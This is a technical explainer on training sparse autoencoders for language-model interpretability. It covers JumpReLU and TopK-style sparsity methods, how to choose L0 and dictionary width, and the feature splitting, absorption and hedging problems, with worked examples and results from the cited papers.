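JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold, learned during training. Suppose a latent's pre-activation is 1.3 and its threshold is 1. Raising the threshold to 1.01 changes neither the reconstruction nor the number of active latents, so the gradient of the loss with respect to the threshold is zero. The loss stays constant until the threshold passes 1.3, then jumps.

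Averaged over many inputs, however, the loss is smooth, because raising the threshold slightly switches off the latent on a small fraction of them. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive the gradient of this average:

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\,2\theta_i\, v_i \cdot (x - \hat{x}) \,\big|\, z_i = \theta_i\big] - \lambda\Big)\, p_i(\theta_i)$$

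The expectation is the average reconstruction error added by switching the latent off on inputs right at the threshold, and λ is the resulting drop in the penalty. The density p_i(θ_i) measures how common such inputs are. If λ is larger than the added error, the gradient is negative and the threshold rises.

A batch almost never contains an input exactly at the threshold, so the method uses inputs close to it. For a batch of N inputs, the estimate is

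$$\frac{1}{N\varepsilon} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \Big(2\theta_i\, v_i \cdot (x_n - \hat{x}_n) - \lambda\Big)\, \mathbf{1}\big[\,|z_{i,n} - \theta_i| < \varepsilon/2\,\big]$$

The bandwidth ε is the width of the window. With θ = 0.05 and ε = 0.001, only inputs with pre-activations between 0.0495 and 0.0505 affect the threshold. In code, this is a straight-through estimator, which uses the real jump in the forward pass and an invented derivative that is non-zero inside the window in the backward pass.

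The bandwidth is also a hyperparameter. Too small a bandwidth makes the estimate noisy because few inputs fall in the window, while too large a bandwidth biases it by including inputs on which the latent's effect is different. Rajamanoharan and colleagues settled on 0.001, for activations with a mean squared norm of 1, and found that it transferred well between models and layers.

A bandwidth of 0.001 doesn't carry over to other scalings. Under the scaling Conerly and colleagues use, it would correspond to about 0.048 for Gemma-2-2B. They use a bandwidth of 2, so their window is roughly 40 times wider. SAELens advises training the original version on at least two billion tokens, and raising the bandwidth if L0 hasn't fallen by the end of training. Both suggestions make sense if too few inputs are reaching the window to move the thresholds.

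### Anthropic's tanh penalty

In the original JumpReLU method, the sparsity penalty trains only the thresholds, and the other weights learn purely to reconstruct. Conerly and colleagues let the straight-through gradient reach all parameters and replace the count with a smooth function:

$$S(f) = \sum_i \tanh\big(c\, f_i \|v_i\|_2\big), \qquad c = 4$$

For a decoder column of length 1, the penalty is 0.38 at an activation of 0.1, 0.96 at 0.5, and almost exactly 1 at anything above 1. It therefore pushes small activations towards zero, as L1 does, but is close to a plain count of active latents when activations are larger. Shrinkage is negligible at the suggested λ of 20 because, by the earlier calculation, a latent acting alone reduces the loss only when its activation is above √20, or about 4.5, where the tanh curve is essentially flat.

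The sparsity coefficient λ rises linearly from zero to 20 over the whole run. L0 halfway through therefore reflects a λ of only 10, and you can't tell from it whether the run will reach its target. λ is still rising from 16 to 20 during the last fifth of training, while the learning rate decays. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead finish the ramp within 10,000 steps, or about 40 million of their eight billion tokens. According to SAELens, the tanh version is somewhat easier to train but has more hyperparameters.

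### Reaching a chosen L0 with a penalty

With L1 and JumpReLU, the trainer chooses a price, and L0 depends on how many latents are worth firing at that price. This in turn depends on the strengths of the features in that model, and on the dictionary, which is itself changing. Bussmann and colleagues list the JumpReLU penalties they used to get close to three L0 values:

| L0 aimed for | λ on GPT-2 small | λ on Gemma-2-2B |
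|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.004 | 0.02 |
| 32 | 0.0018 | 0.005 |
| 64 | 0.0008 | 0.001 |

On GPT-2 small, doubling L0 required dividing λ by a little over 2. On Gemma-2-2B, the first doubling required dividing λ by 4 and the second by 5. If a trainer tuned λ on GPT-2 small and multiplied it by 5 for Gemma, the result would be correct at an L0 of 16 but four times too high at 64.

An L1 penalty controls L0 only indirectly, through its coefficient λ. In *Mind the Tail* (2026), SAEs trained on ImageNet images with an L1 penalty had an L0 of 6.75 at λ = 0.1 and 150.69 at λ = 0.01. A straight line between these points on logarithmic axes suggests trying λ ≈ 0.03 for an L0 of 32, though a third run would have to confirm it. The BatchTopK SAEs in the same experiment reached L0s of 16.04 and 32.12 for targets of 16 and 32.

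Rajamanoharan and colleagues offer a way to avoid the search, which is to penalise the distance from a target:

$$\lambda \left(\frac{\|f\|_0}{L_0^{\text{target}}} - 1\right)^2$$

With λ = 1, their SAEs ended close to the targets. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also trains JumpReLU SAEs to a target, at 80 and 160 active latents, with the penalty weight fixed at 1 and the bandwidth at 0.001. As written, though, the formula compares each input's count with the target. If the target is 80 and half the inputs fire 40 latents while the other half fire 120, the average meets the target, but the penalty is still 0.25. The penalty therefore discourages counts from varying between inputs, which is part of what makes JumpReLU attractive. Averaging the count over the batch before squaring can avoid this problem.

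Other influences in training can also move L0 away from its target. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) added random noise to the pre-activations of JumpReLU SAEs with a target L0 of 256. L0 fell to 122 and 203 in the two noisiest settings, and overshot the target by 30% at another noise level. Ordinary training doesn't add this noise, but the final L0 still needs checking.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take another approach in *SynthSAEBench*, where a controller adjusts λ during training. It multiplies λ by a factor m, which starts at 1, and repeats four steps after every batch:

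1. Update a running average of L0, giving the new batch a weight of 1%.
2. Estimate from this average whether L0 is moving towards the target or away from it.
3. Calculate a step size Δ = 0.0003 × g × tanh(10 × relative error), where the relative error is the distance from the target divided by the target. The factor g is normally 1, but drops to 0.01 if L0 is already approaching the target, to prevent overshooting.
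4. Multiply m by 1 + Δ if L0 is too high, or by 1 − Δ if it is too low, and keep m between 0.01 and 100.

Suppose the target is 25 and the running average stays at 30. The relative error is 0.2, so Δ is about 0.00029, and λ doubles after roughly 2,400 batches. That is a small part of the benchmark's runs, which last about 195,000 batches. But a run of 50 million tokens at Anthropic's batch size lasts only about 1,500 batches, so the controller can raise λ by at most a factor of 1.6. A run that short needs a good starting value for λ or a constant larger than 0.0003.

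### Which differences are larger than the noise

The best-supported result is that L1 reconstructs less well than the alternatives. *SAEBench* compared seven kinds of SAE on Gemma-2-2B at 65,000 latents and many sparsity levels. Below an L0 of 100, BatchTopK reconstructed best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU and Gated, with L1 last. Between 100 and 500, most of the differences nearly vanished, but L1 was still behind. *SynthSAEBench*, which used five seeds at each L0, also found that L1 reconstructed less well than BatchTopK and JumpReLU. For most methods, the spread between seeds was too small to see on the plots.

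L1 scored highest on one *SAEBench* test, one-latent probing at an L0 above 200. This is weak evidence for L1, because probing scores fell in a narrow range and Chanin's later measurements showed that the original probing test is noisy.

BatchTopK and JumpReLU are much harder to rank. In *SynthSAEBench* they had nearly identical classification scores at L0s of 20 and 25, and similar reconstruction. In Bussmann and colleagues' experiments, BatchTopK outperformed JumpReLU on GPT-2 small at every sparsity level. On Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error, but JumpReLU did less damage to the language model's predictions at k = 32 and 64. The JumpReLU runs only approximately matched the others' L0, which makes small differences hard to interpret.

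Lieberum and colleagues chose JumpReLU for Gemma Scope because they considered it slightly better than the alternatives, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites that judgement as its reason for using JumpReLU on the Qwen3 models. JumpReLU's popularity in large public suites is therefore not independent evidence that it works better.

BatchTopK has a small but fairly consistent advantage over TopK. Bussmann and colleagues found it on two models and at several values of k, and *SAEBench* found it at low L0. However, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that whether BatchTopK or TopK agrees better between seeds depends on the model.

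None of the newer rules clearly produces more interpretable latents than the others. In a blind study by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, five people rated 405 latents from JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs, and the ratings were similar. JumpReLU and TopK did produce more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did, and these tend to be less interpretable. They made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, but they are a larger share of the latents active on any given token because they fire so often. In a dictionary of 131,072, 0.06% is about 79 latents, which together would account for at least 8 of the latents active on an average token.

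With quality this close, ease of training is a reasonable tiebreaker. BatchTopK is a sensible default because setting k gives the target L0 without a search, especially for runs well below two billion tokens. JumpReLU is worth the extra tuning mainly for large runs, or when damage to the language model's predictions matters more than squared error.

### Adding a penalty back to TopK

Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026) found in *Beyond the Hard Budget* that TopK can benefit from a sparsity penalty, even though it was meant to make such penalties unnecessary. They tested two penalties, both applied before TopK selects the k largest activations. One is an L1 penalty on only the latents that aren't selected, so it doesn't directly shrink the activations that the SAE uses.

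The second penalises the ratio of the activations' sum to their Euclidean norm. Four equal activations of 2 have a ratio of 8/4 = 2, while a single activation of any size has a ratio of 1. So the penalty favours codes dominated by a few latents, and scaling all the activations equally doesn't change it.

The experiments covered three image models, two datasets and three values of k, with three seeds each. The main measure was a monosemanticity score, which is higher when the images that activate a latent resemble one another. The first penalty raised the mean score in all 18 combinations with almost no change in reconstruction. The gain was largest on a supervised vision transformer, where the score rose from 0.189 to 0.290 in one setting, and smallest on SigLIP2, where it rose from 0.586 to 0.594. Improvement in all 18 combinations is very unlikely to be noise, although a single gain as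 small as the one on SigLIP2 could be. The second penalty's gains were smaller, and some on SigLIP2 were within 0.001 of zero. Both penalties largely removed TopK's overfitting to k.

The first penalty skips the selected latents. Applying it to them as well hurt reconstruction much more as λ grew, as the shrinkage calculation would predict. Both penalties also skip any latent that no input in the batch selects. Without that exemption, the number of dead latents in one setting rose from 40 to 2,514 out of 8,192. Jacquier and colleagues tested only image models and left combining the method with BatchTopK to future work.

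## Choosing how many latents fire on each input

Most papers on SAEs treat L0 as a free choice, training SAEs at several sparsity levels and comparing their curves of reconstruction against L0. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) describes such curves as a Pareto front, along which better reconstruction always comes with less sparsity. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models, at six L0 targets between 50 and 820. Other projects aim for a customary range. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026), which studies how fine-tuning changes activations, aimed for an L0 of 20 to 50. It chose a run with an L0 of 31.4, after other settings had given values from 7.5 to 7,941.

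In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that L0 has a correct value and that most public SAEs have an L0 below it. Their companion post, *the sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, identifies two assumptions behind the usual plots of sparsity against reconstruction, both of which are false on artificial data. One is that better reconstruction at a given L0 means a better SAE. The other is that any reasonably small L0 is valid, so lowering it makes fewer latents fire without changing their directions.

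### Why firing too few latents changes the dictionary

Suppose two features have perpendicular directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each has strength 1 when present. They appear together in 50% of inputs, the first appears alone in 40%, and the second appears alone in 10%. The SAE has two latents and no biases, its encoder is the transpose of its decoder, and only one latent may fire on each input.

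The correct dictionary contains the two feature directions. With this dictionary, the SAE can reconstruct only one feature when both are present, so the squared error is 1. If the second latent is replaced with the normalised sum of the two features, (0.71, 0.71), it reconstructs the combination exactly. When only the second feature is present, the same latent fires at 0.71 and gives (0.5, 0.5), a squared error of 0.5.

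| Features present | Share of inputs | Error, correct dictionary | Error, blended dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| First only | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 10% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average | | 0.50 | 0.05 |

The blended dictionary has a tenth of the error, so training favours it, although none of its latents represents the second feature. The first latent still points in the right direction, but it fires on only 40% of inputs, while its feature is present in 90%.

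Inputs contain 1.5 features on average, so a BatchTopK SAE with k = 1.5 could fire two latents on half the inputs and one on the rest, and the correct dictionary would have no error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard the blending of features as a form of feature hedging, in which an SAE with too little capacity mixes features that occur together. A dictionary that is too narrow also causes hedging.

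They prove a more general result for TopK SAEs with perpendicular features, a transposed encoder and no biases. Start from the correct dictionary and tilt latent i, which has direction u_i, slightly towards another feature u_j:

$$v_i(\varepsilon) = \frac{u_i + \varepsilon u_j}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}}$$

The tilt helps on inputs where latent i fires and feature j is present, but latent j misses the top k. If the two features have strengths a_i and a_j, the error on such an input is

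$$\frac{(a_j - \varepsilon a_i)^2}{1+\varepsilon^2}$$

which falls at a rate of 2a_i a_j as ε leaves zero. On inputs where the tilt hurts, the error grows only with ε². With strengths of 1 and ε = 0.01, each helpful input saves about 0.02 and each input without feature j costs about 0.0001. A small enough tilt therefore always lowers the average error, and the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the loss. Gradient descent would move away from it even if training started there.

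The proof only requires that some inputs contain more than k features. With plain TopK, this can happen even when k equals the average number of features per input, because some inputs have more than the average. BatchTopK can let more than k latents fire on those inputs, which is another reason to prefer it to TopK.

### Experiments with known features

The smallest experiment used five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each was present in 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2, and one feature had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then set L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct dictionary, to rule out bad initialization. Training tilted the latents for the other four features towards the feature they were correlated with. When the correlation was −0.4, these latents tilted away from that feature,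 and when there was no correlation, they didn't tilt.

Negative mixing could be common in language models, because most concepts rarely occur together. For example, a latent for French poetry might contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter".

The theorem doesn't fully explain these results. It predicts a positive tilt whenever two features sometimes occur together, even if they are uncorrelated. In the worked example, the features still blend even though they coincide slightly less often than chance (50% of inputs instead of 54%). The product a_i a_j can't be negative, so the theorem doesn't cover negative mixing, although the paper suggests it does. A more likely explanation is the decoder bias, which the theorem leaves out. The bias can supply the average amount of a missing feature on every input, so mixing that feature into a latent helps only by correcting for deviations from that average.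 When the latent fires, the average deviation is zero for independent features and negative for anti-correlated ones.

A larger experiment used 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations between the features and about 11 present in an average input. The SAEs had 50 latents, enough for every feature. At an L0 of 11, the SAE learned all 50 features. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary when it was also limited to five latents. At L0s of 1 and 2, the trained SAEs explained more than twice as much variance as the correct dictionary, though their latents barely resembled any feature. On a plot of reconstruction against L0, the correct dictionary would come last at every L0 below 11.

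Firing too many latents also damages the dictionary, because the loss then no longer singles out one solution. In the two-feature example, suppose that both latents may fire on every input. A dictionary with directions proportional to (2, −1) and (−1, 2) then reconstructs everything. For instance,

$$(1, 0) = \tfrac{2}{3}(2, -1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-1, 2)$$

The incorrect dictionary reconstructs the inputs as well as the correct one, but it uses two latents on every input instead of an average of 1.5. Only limiting the average to close to 1.5 rules it out.

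Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think setting L0 too low may be worse than setting it too high. In the 50-feature experiment, every latent was affected at an L0 of 5, while many were still correct at 18. But too high an L0 can also do damage. In *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, an earlier post on the same problem, an L0 of 8 broke most of the latents when about five of 20 features were present at a time. The post also found that too low an L0 damages the latents for common features first, while too high an L0 first damages those for rare features.

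The direction in which L0 changes during training also matters. An SAE that starts with too many active latents recovers the correct features when L0 comes down to the true value, but one that starts with too few can get stuck, and raising L0 afterwards does not fix it. Anyone unsure of the right value should therefore start with a high k and lower it gradually.

### Detecting mixing from the decoder

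Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for signs of mixing in the dictionary itself. Their measure is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions:

$$c_{dec} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(v_i, v_j)|$$

If two latents both contain some of the same frequent feature, their directions become more similar. When their cosine similarities with that feature are γ_i and γ_j and they share nothing else, their cosine similarity to each other is γ_iγ_j. Mixing features this way therefore raises c_dec, so the best L0 should be where c_dec is lowest. An earlier version of the paper instead projected training inputs onto the decoder directions and looked for unexpectedly large projections. This method gave similar results.

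In the 50-feature experiment, c_dec was lowest at the true L0 of 11. It was still lowest at roughly the true L0 when the 50 features were represented in only 40 dimensions, so that they overlapped.

The measure c_dec is not very sensitive to mild mixing. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, random directions have an average absolute cosine similarity of about 0.0166. If every latent had a similarity of 0.2 with one shared feature, c_dec would rise to about 0.0404, but at 0.1 it would reach only 0.0185. Mixing confined to a few latents would barely change c_dec, because it averages over all 537 million pairs in a dictionary of 32,768 latents.

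*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) explains that decoder directions can also be similar because many latents may tile a single curved feature, with neighbouring tiles pointing in nearly the same direction. In some SAEs, the paper found between 10 and 100 latents that had a neighbour with a similarity above 0.97. That is too few to distort c_dec, since even 100 identical latents would add only about 0.00001 to the average in a dictionary of 32,768. The effect could be larger on the image model Inception-v1, where a meaningful fraction of latents had such neighbours.

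### The elbow near 200 on Gemma and Llama

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1B. They ran three seeds at each L0, using 500 million tokens per run. They also tested the SAEs on more than 100 sparse probing tasks, which use labels and so provide a separate check on c_dec.

On both models, c_dec rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and probing scores were best at that elbow. On Llama, c_dec also had a clear minimum, as it did on the artificial data. On Gemma, it stayed nearly flat over a long range above the elbow, and its minimum was somewhere in that range. c_dec can therefore rule out an L0 that is clearly too low, but it can't always identify the best one.

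Longer runs of a billion tokens on layer 12 of Gemma compared BatchTopK with JumpReLU. c_dec was lowest at an L0 of around 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU. At high L0, JumpReLU did much better than BatchTopK on probing, and its c_dec rose less. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect this is because JumpReLU has a separate threshold for each latent.

They found a related problem when they plotted how strongly inputs project onto the decoder directions. If a dictionary doesn't mix features, most projections should be near zero, because most features are absent from any one input. At L0s of 10 and 2,000, the distribution was wide, which suggests that the latents mix features heavily. At 750, the central peak was even narrower than at 200, but a separate hump appeared above 10, probably because an L0 of 750 is too high for some latents and too low for others. If so, no single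 L0 suits every latent in a BatchTopK SAE.

The agreement with probing is encouraging but doesn't prove that 200 is the true L0. Probing scores could drop at low L0 because latents mix features, or because latents point in the right direction but fail to fire on many inputs where their feature is present.

*SynthSAEBench* shows how the second cause can produce a peak. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs at L0s from 15 to 45 on the benchmark's data, which has a true L0 of 34. As L0 rose, latents fired on more of the inputs that contained their feature, but also fired more often when it was absent. An L0 of about 25 worked well for most methods, but no L0 gave full recovery. The best F1 score, which combines the two kinds of error, was 0.88, compared with 0.974 for classifiers trained directly on the labels.

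A best value below 34 is consistent with the theory, because those SAEs had far fewer latents than the data had features. In a smaller test, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an SAE 25 latents for the 50 features of the earlier experiment. It learned its cleanest dictionary at an L0 near 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common features are present in an input on average. c_dec was also lowest there. The correct L0 therefore depends on the width, and 200 is an estimate for SAEs with about 32,768 latents.

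### Are most public SAEs too sparse?

Many of the SAEs on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring public SAEs, have an L0 below 100, even for large models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the right L0 for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B is 200 to 250, and conclude that most public SAEs fire too few latents. Barez and colleagues say k is commonly 32 to 150, which is also below that estimate.

If they are right, the previous section's comparisons of sparsity rules need re-examining. BatchTopK's clearest lead in reconstruction was at L0s below 100, where a better score may partly reflect more effective mixing. Steering, which pushes a model's activations along a latent's direction to change its behaviour, would also work less well, because a latent that mixes "dog", "cat" and "bird" would push the model towards a combination that no real token represents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this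 helps explain disappointing steering results, but they didn't test it.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, found supporting evidence in embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They looked for latents that detect words starting with "a". In an SAE with 2,048 latents and k = 32, the best one fired on only 24% of words starting with "ab", while a more specific latent, whose direction mixed "ab" with "a", fired on 87%. This is the same saving as in the worked example, with one mixed latent firing in place of two. In an SAE with 131,072 latents and k = 128, the general "a" latent fired on 95% of "ab" words.

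The wider SAE also had a larger k, so either the width or k could have been responsible. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs the same k as the largest, the general latent no longer disappeared at intermediate widths. They also predict that Anthropic's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet are too sparse, because latents for related places in San Francisco have similar directions. The evidence for this prediction is weaker, since the model's own features for those places may also have similar directions.

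A small L0 makes the active latents easier to analyze, though. People can read a list of 20 active latents but not one of 200. Circuit analysis, which traces how latents in one layer affect those in the next, also takes more work as L0 grows. With 20 active latents in each of two layers, there are 400 possible connections per token, and with 200 there are 40,000.

Lower L0 can improve automated interpretability scores too. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) found that TopK and BatchTopK SAEs tended to be less interpretable at k = 128 than at k = 32. *CE-Bench* (2025), a benchmark that compares latents across contrasting texts, also reports lower interpretability when more latents are active, and its final score penalizes this. However, it tuned the size of the penalty to match existing methods' results, so the penalty is not independent evidence for a small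 L0. These scores depend only on when a latent fires, so they don't measure whether its direction is free of other features.

Choosing separate L0 values for training and for reading the results avoids much of this conflict. A researcher can train the dictionary at an L0 of 200 and then show only the 20 strongest latents for each token. The reconstruction from those latents is somewhat worse than if the SAE had been trained at the lower L0. In the 20-feature experiment in *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, the SAE trained at the correct k of 5 had correct directions, but its error when cut to four latents was 0.53, compared with 0.42 for an SAE trained at k = 4.

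Trimming can hide information even when the dictionary is perfect. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) analyses activations with one stable component and random variation spread over many other directions. Suppose the stable component has strength 1 and the variation has a total squared size of 4, spread evenly over 100 directions, so that a typical component of the variation is about 0.2. If each latent fires only above 0.5, the SAE keeps the stable component but loses about 95% of the variation, which made up most of the activation. A short list of strong latents may therefore be a poor guide to processes that use many weak directions.

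### Does a language model have one true L0?

In the artificial data, a feature is either absent or present at a strength near 1, so counting the features present is easy. Real features may have a continuous range of strengths, with many barely above zero. The count would then depend on the threshold for calling a feature present, and the best L0 would be a range instead of a single number. In that case we would expect a flat stretch in the c_dec curve, as Gemma's has. Some features may also not be linear directions, a possibility that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso leave out of their analysis.

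A commenter on the earlier post asked what happens if a model has almost endlessly many features, each rarer than the last. The reply was that L0 counts only the features active at once, which can be few even if the total is infinite. That seems right for rare features, but it doesn't address weak ones.

*Invariant Atoms* (2026) offers some evidence that the exact number matters less than *Sparse but Wrong* suggests. It trained a different kind of sparse dictionary at various values of k and measured how well the dictionary's directions, which it calls atoms, separate meanings. On Llama-3.1-8B, the score stayed between 1.68 and 1.91 at every k tested, including k = 4. On a DeepSeek model, the score was below 1 at very small k and above 1 at larger k. But at k = 4, the Llama reconstructions had a cosine similarity of only 0.36 with the original activations. A dictionary can therefore separate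 meanings while missing most of the activation, and its directions may still be mixtures.

Varying the JumpReLU penalty λ might show whether a language model has one true L0. On the 50-feature data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that a wide range of penalties gave an L0 close to the true value of 11. Once each feature has its own latent, a moderate change in the penalty doesn't make any latent worth dropping. If a language model has one true L0, a wide range of penalties should likewise give an L0 close to it. The JumpReLU penalties that Bussmann and colleagues published only reach an L0 of 64, well below the estimates of 200 to 300, so they can't test this.

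### Other ways to pick L0

Using c_dec to choose L0 requires training an SAE at every candidate value, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried to find the minimum of c_dec within a single run. Every 100 steps, their procedure measures how the last change in L0 affected c_dec, estimates the slope and passes it to the Adam optimiser, which adjusts L0. A small downward bias keeps L0 falling across the flat region above the true value. The procedure worked very well on artificial data but needed a lot of tuning on language models. It can easily overshoot because c_dec takes many steps to respond to a change in L0, and too low an L0 can permanently damage the SAE.

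Another approach is to train at several sparsity levels at once. *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* adds together two reconstruction losses, one with too few active latents and one with too many. With the right balance between them, the SAE recovered all 20 features without training at the true L0. The trainer still has to find that balance, and the post tested the method only on artificial data. Gao and colleagues also add a second reconstruction loss, with 4k active latents, but their aim was to stop SAEs from overfitting to k.

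*Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* applies a similar idea to every k up to 128. Its SAE had almost the same interpretability score with 128 active latents as with 32, and it reconstructed as well as the best SAEs trained for a single k. This is convenient for anyone who wants to change L0 after training. Neither result shows whether the latents are free of mixing, for the reasons already given.

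Other methods vary the number of latents by input. *AdaptiveK* (2025) trains a linear probe to estimate how complex a text is, then gives more complex texts more latents. The trainer still has to choose the minimum and maximum k, and so still needs to find a suitable average. Approximate feature activation SAEs rely on the fact that if the active features are nearly perpendicular, the squares of their strengths should add up to the squared length of the activation. The SAE adds latents until the two roughly match. According to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, this seems to produce much higher L0s than most people consider practical. Description-length methods, which favour the dictionary that compresses the activations best, can't choose L0 at a fixed width, because they compare only SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction.

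For now, a small sweep over L0 is probably the most reliable option. For an SAE with about 32,768 latents on a model similar to Gemma-2-2B, L0s of 50, 100, 200 and 400 would cover both current practice and the suggested correction. If c_dec and probing results both improve up to 200 and then level off, 200 is a sensible choice. If they disagree, the choice should depend on the intended use, with more weight on probing when the SAE has to detect known concepts. Where no labelled data exists, as for many models of biology or chemistry, c_dec may be the only practical check that L0 is not too low.

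## Choosing the size of the dictionary

A wider SAE almost always reconstructs better. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small. As the width increased from 768 to 98,304, the squared error fell from 2.72 to 1.14, while L0 stayed between 35 and 44. If low error were the goal, the best width would be the largest that fits in memory.

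Some of the extra latents in a larger dictionary represent features that a smaller one missed. Others split features that the smaller one already had, and some of these splits make the general latents less reliable.

### Feature splitting

In feature splitting, several specific latents replace one general latent as width grows. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64 text, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. A wider SAE had three base64 latents instead, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII.

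Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (*A is for Absorption*, 2024) found a simpler case of splitting in a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents. One latent fires on tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another on those that start with a capital "L". To detect such splits, they trained a classifier to predict whether a token starts with L, using the best latent, then the best two, and so on. They counted an extra latent as part of a split if it raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. For "L", the second latent added about 0.08 and later ones added less than 0.01 each.

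Splitting is common in wide SAEs. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) tested a BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40 on Gemma-2-2B. The SAE split each first-letter feature across three latents on average.

How much this matters is debatable. Chanin and colleagues consider splits like the one for "L" mostly harmless, because both halves are easy to find. Bussmann and colleagues worry more about concepts such as "punctuation mark". If the language model uses that concept as a unit, a dictionary with separate latents for commas, periods and question marks no longer has a latent for it. Two or three latents are easy to collect by hand, but a concept as broad as "noun" could be split into thousands.

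Extra latents can also represent unwanted distinctions. In *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers*, Varadi, Marosi and Antal (2025) trained SAEs with 2,048 to 8,192 latents on a model that reads molecules as strings of characters. Chemists can write the same molecule as several strings. The wider SAEs reconstructed better, but their active latents depended more on which string the model had read.

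### Feature absorption

In feature absorption, the general latent remains but stops firing on some of the inputs it seems to cover. In another Gemma Scope SAE, latent 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with "S", with an F1 score of 0.81, but it doesn't fire on "short". Latent 1085 fires on "short" and its variants instead, and its decoder direction includes some of the "starts with S" direction.

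Chanin and colleagues checked that Gemma uses this component. In a prompt that asks for the first letter of "short", setting latent 1085 to zero made the model much less confident in "S". Zeroing the latent had no significant effect after they removed the "starts with S" component from its direction.

Their proof shows why a sparsity penalty rewards absorption. Let u₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and u₂ the direction for "short", perpendicular and both with strength 1. Let δ measure the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. The first latent has encoder direction u₁ − δu₂ and decoder direction u₁. The second has encoder direction u₂ and decoder direction u₂ + δu₁. On the word "short", the input is u₁ + u₂, so the first latent fires at 1 − δ and the second at 1. The reconstruction is

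$$(1-\delta)\,u_1 + (u_2 + \delta u_1) = u_1 + u_2$$

which is exact for every δ. Other S words are unaffected. But the sum of the activations on "short" falls from 2 to 1 as δ rises to 1, so the L1 penalty favours full absorption, where the "S" latent is silent.

In the proof, the second decoder direction can grow longer than 1, which many L1 recipes don't allow. If we rescale it to length 1, the sum becomes 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which still falls as δ rises from 0 to 1, but only from 2 to about 1.41. TopK and BatchTopK have no sparsity penalty, but absorption frees one of the k active latents to reconstruct something else. A BatchTopK SAE trained on artificial data showed the same pattern.

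The effect doesn't require a strict hierarchy either. When the specific feature appeared without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent still fired on inputs with both features, but at 0.67 instead of 1.

The absorption rate is measured on words whose first letter a linear probe correctly predicts from the raw activations. It is the share of these words on which none of the first-letter latents activate and one other latent clearly represents the letter. The rate is probably an underestimate, because it excludes cases where several latents share the absorption or a first-letter latent still activates weakly. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, with higher rates in wider and sparser SAEs. For the 65,536-latent BatchTopK SAE described above, Bussmann and colleagues measured a rate of 0.49.

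This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a latent as a detector. The inputs on which latent 6510 fires most strongly all fit the label "starts with S", so reading them would not reveal that it misses other words starting with S. A latent for deceptive text could miss some deceptive text in the same way.

### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

Absorption gets worse with width, but *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that a narrow SAE mixes correlated features together, much as an SAE with too low an L0 does.

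Suppose the feature "dog" is present in 25% of inputs and "golden retriever" in 5%, always alongside "dog". Both features have strength 1, and their directions are perpendicular. The SAE has one latent and no biases. If the latent points exactly along "dog", it misses "golden retriever" on 5% of inputs, and the average squared error is 0.05. Adding 0.24 units of "golden retriever" to the latent for every unit of "dog" lowers the error to 0.038. An SAE trained on features with these frequencies learned about the same mixture. A stronger L1 penalty doesn't help, because the mixed latent fires on the same inputs as one that points only along "dog".

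To measure hedging in real SAEs, the team added 64 latents to a trained SAE, then continued training both it and an unextended copy on the same 250 million tokens. If an old latent had been hedging, a new latent should take over the part that didn't belong in the old one, and the old latent's decoder direction would shift along the new latent's. For example, a new latent for CSS stylesheets in web pages took more from a latent for "rel", the HTML attribute used to link them, than from any other latent.

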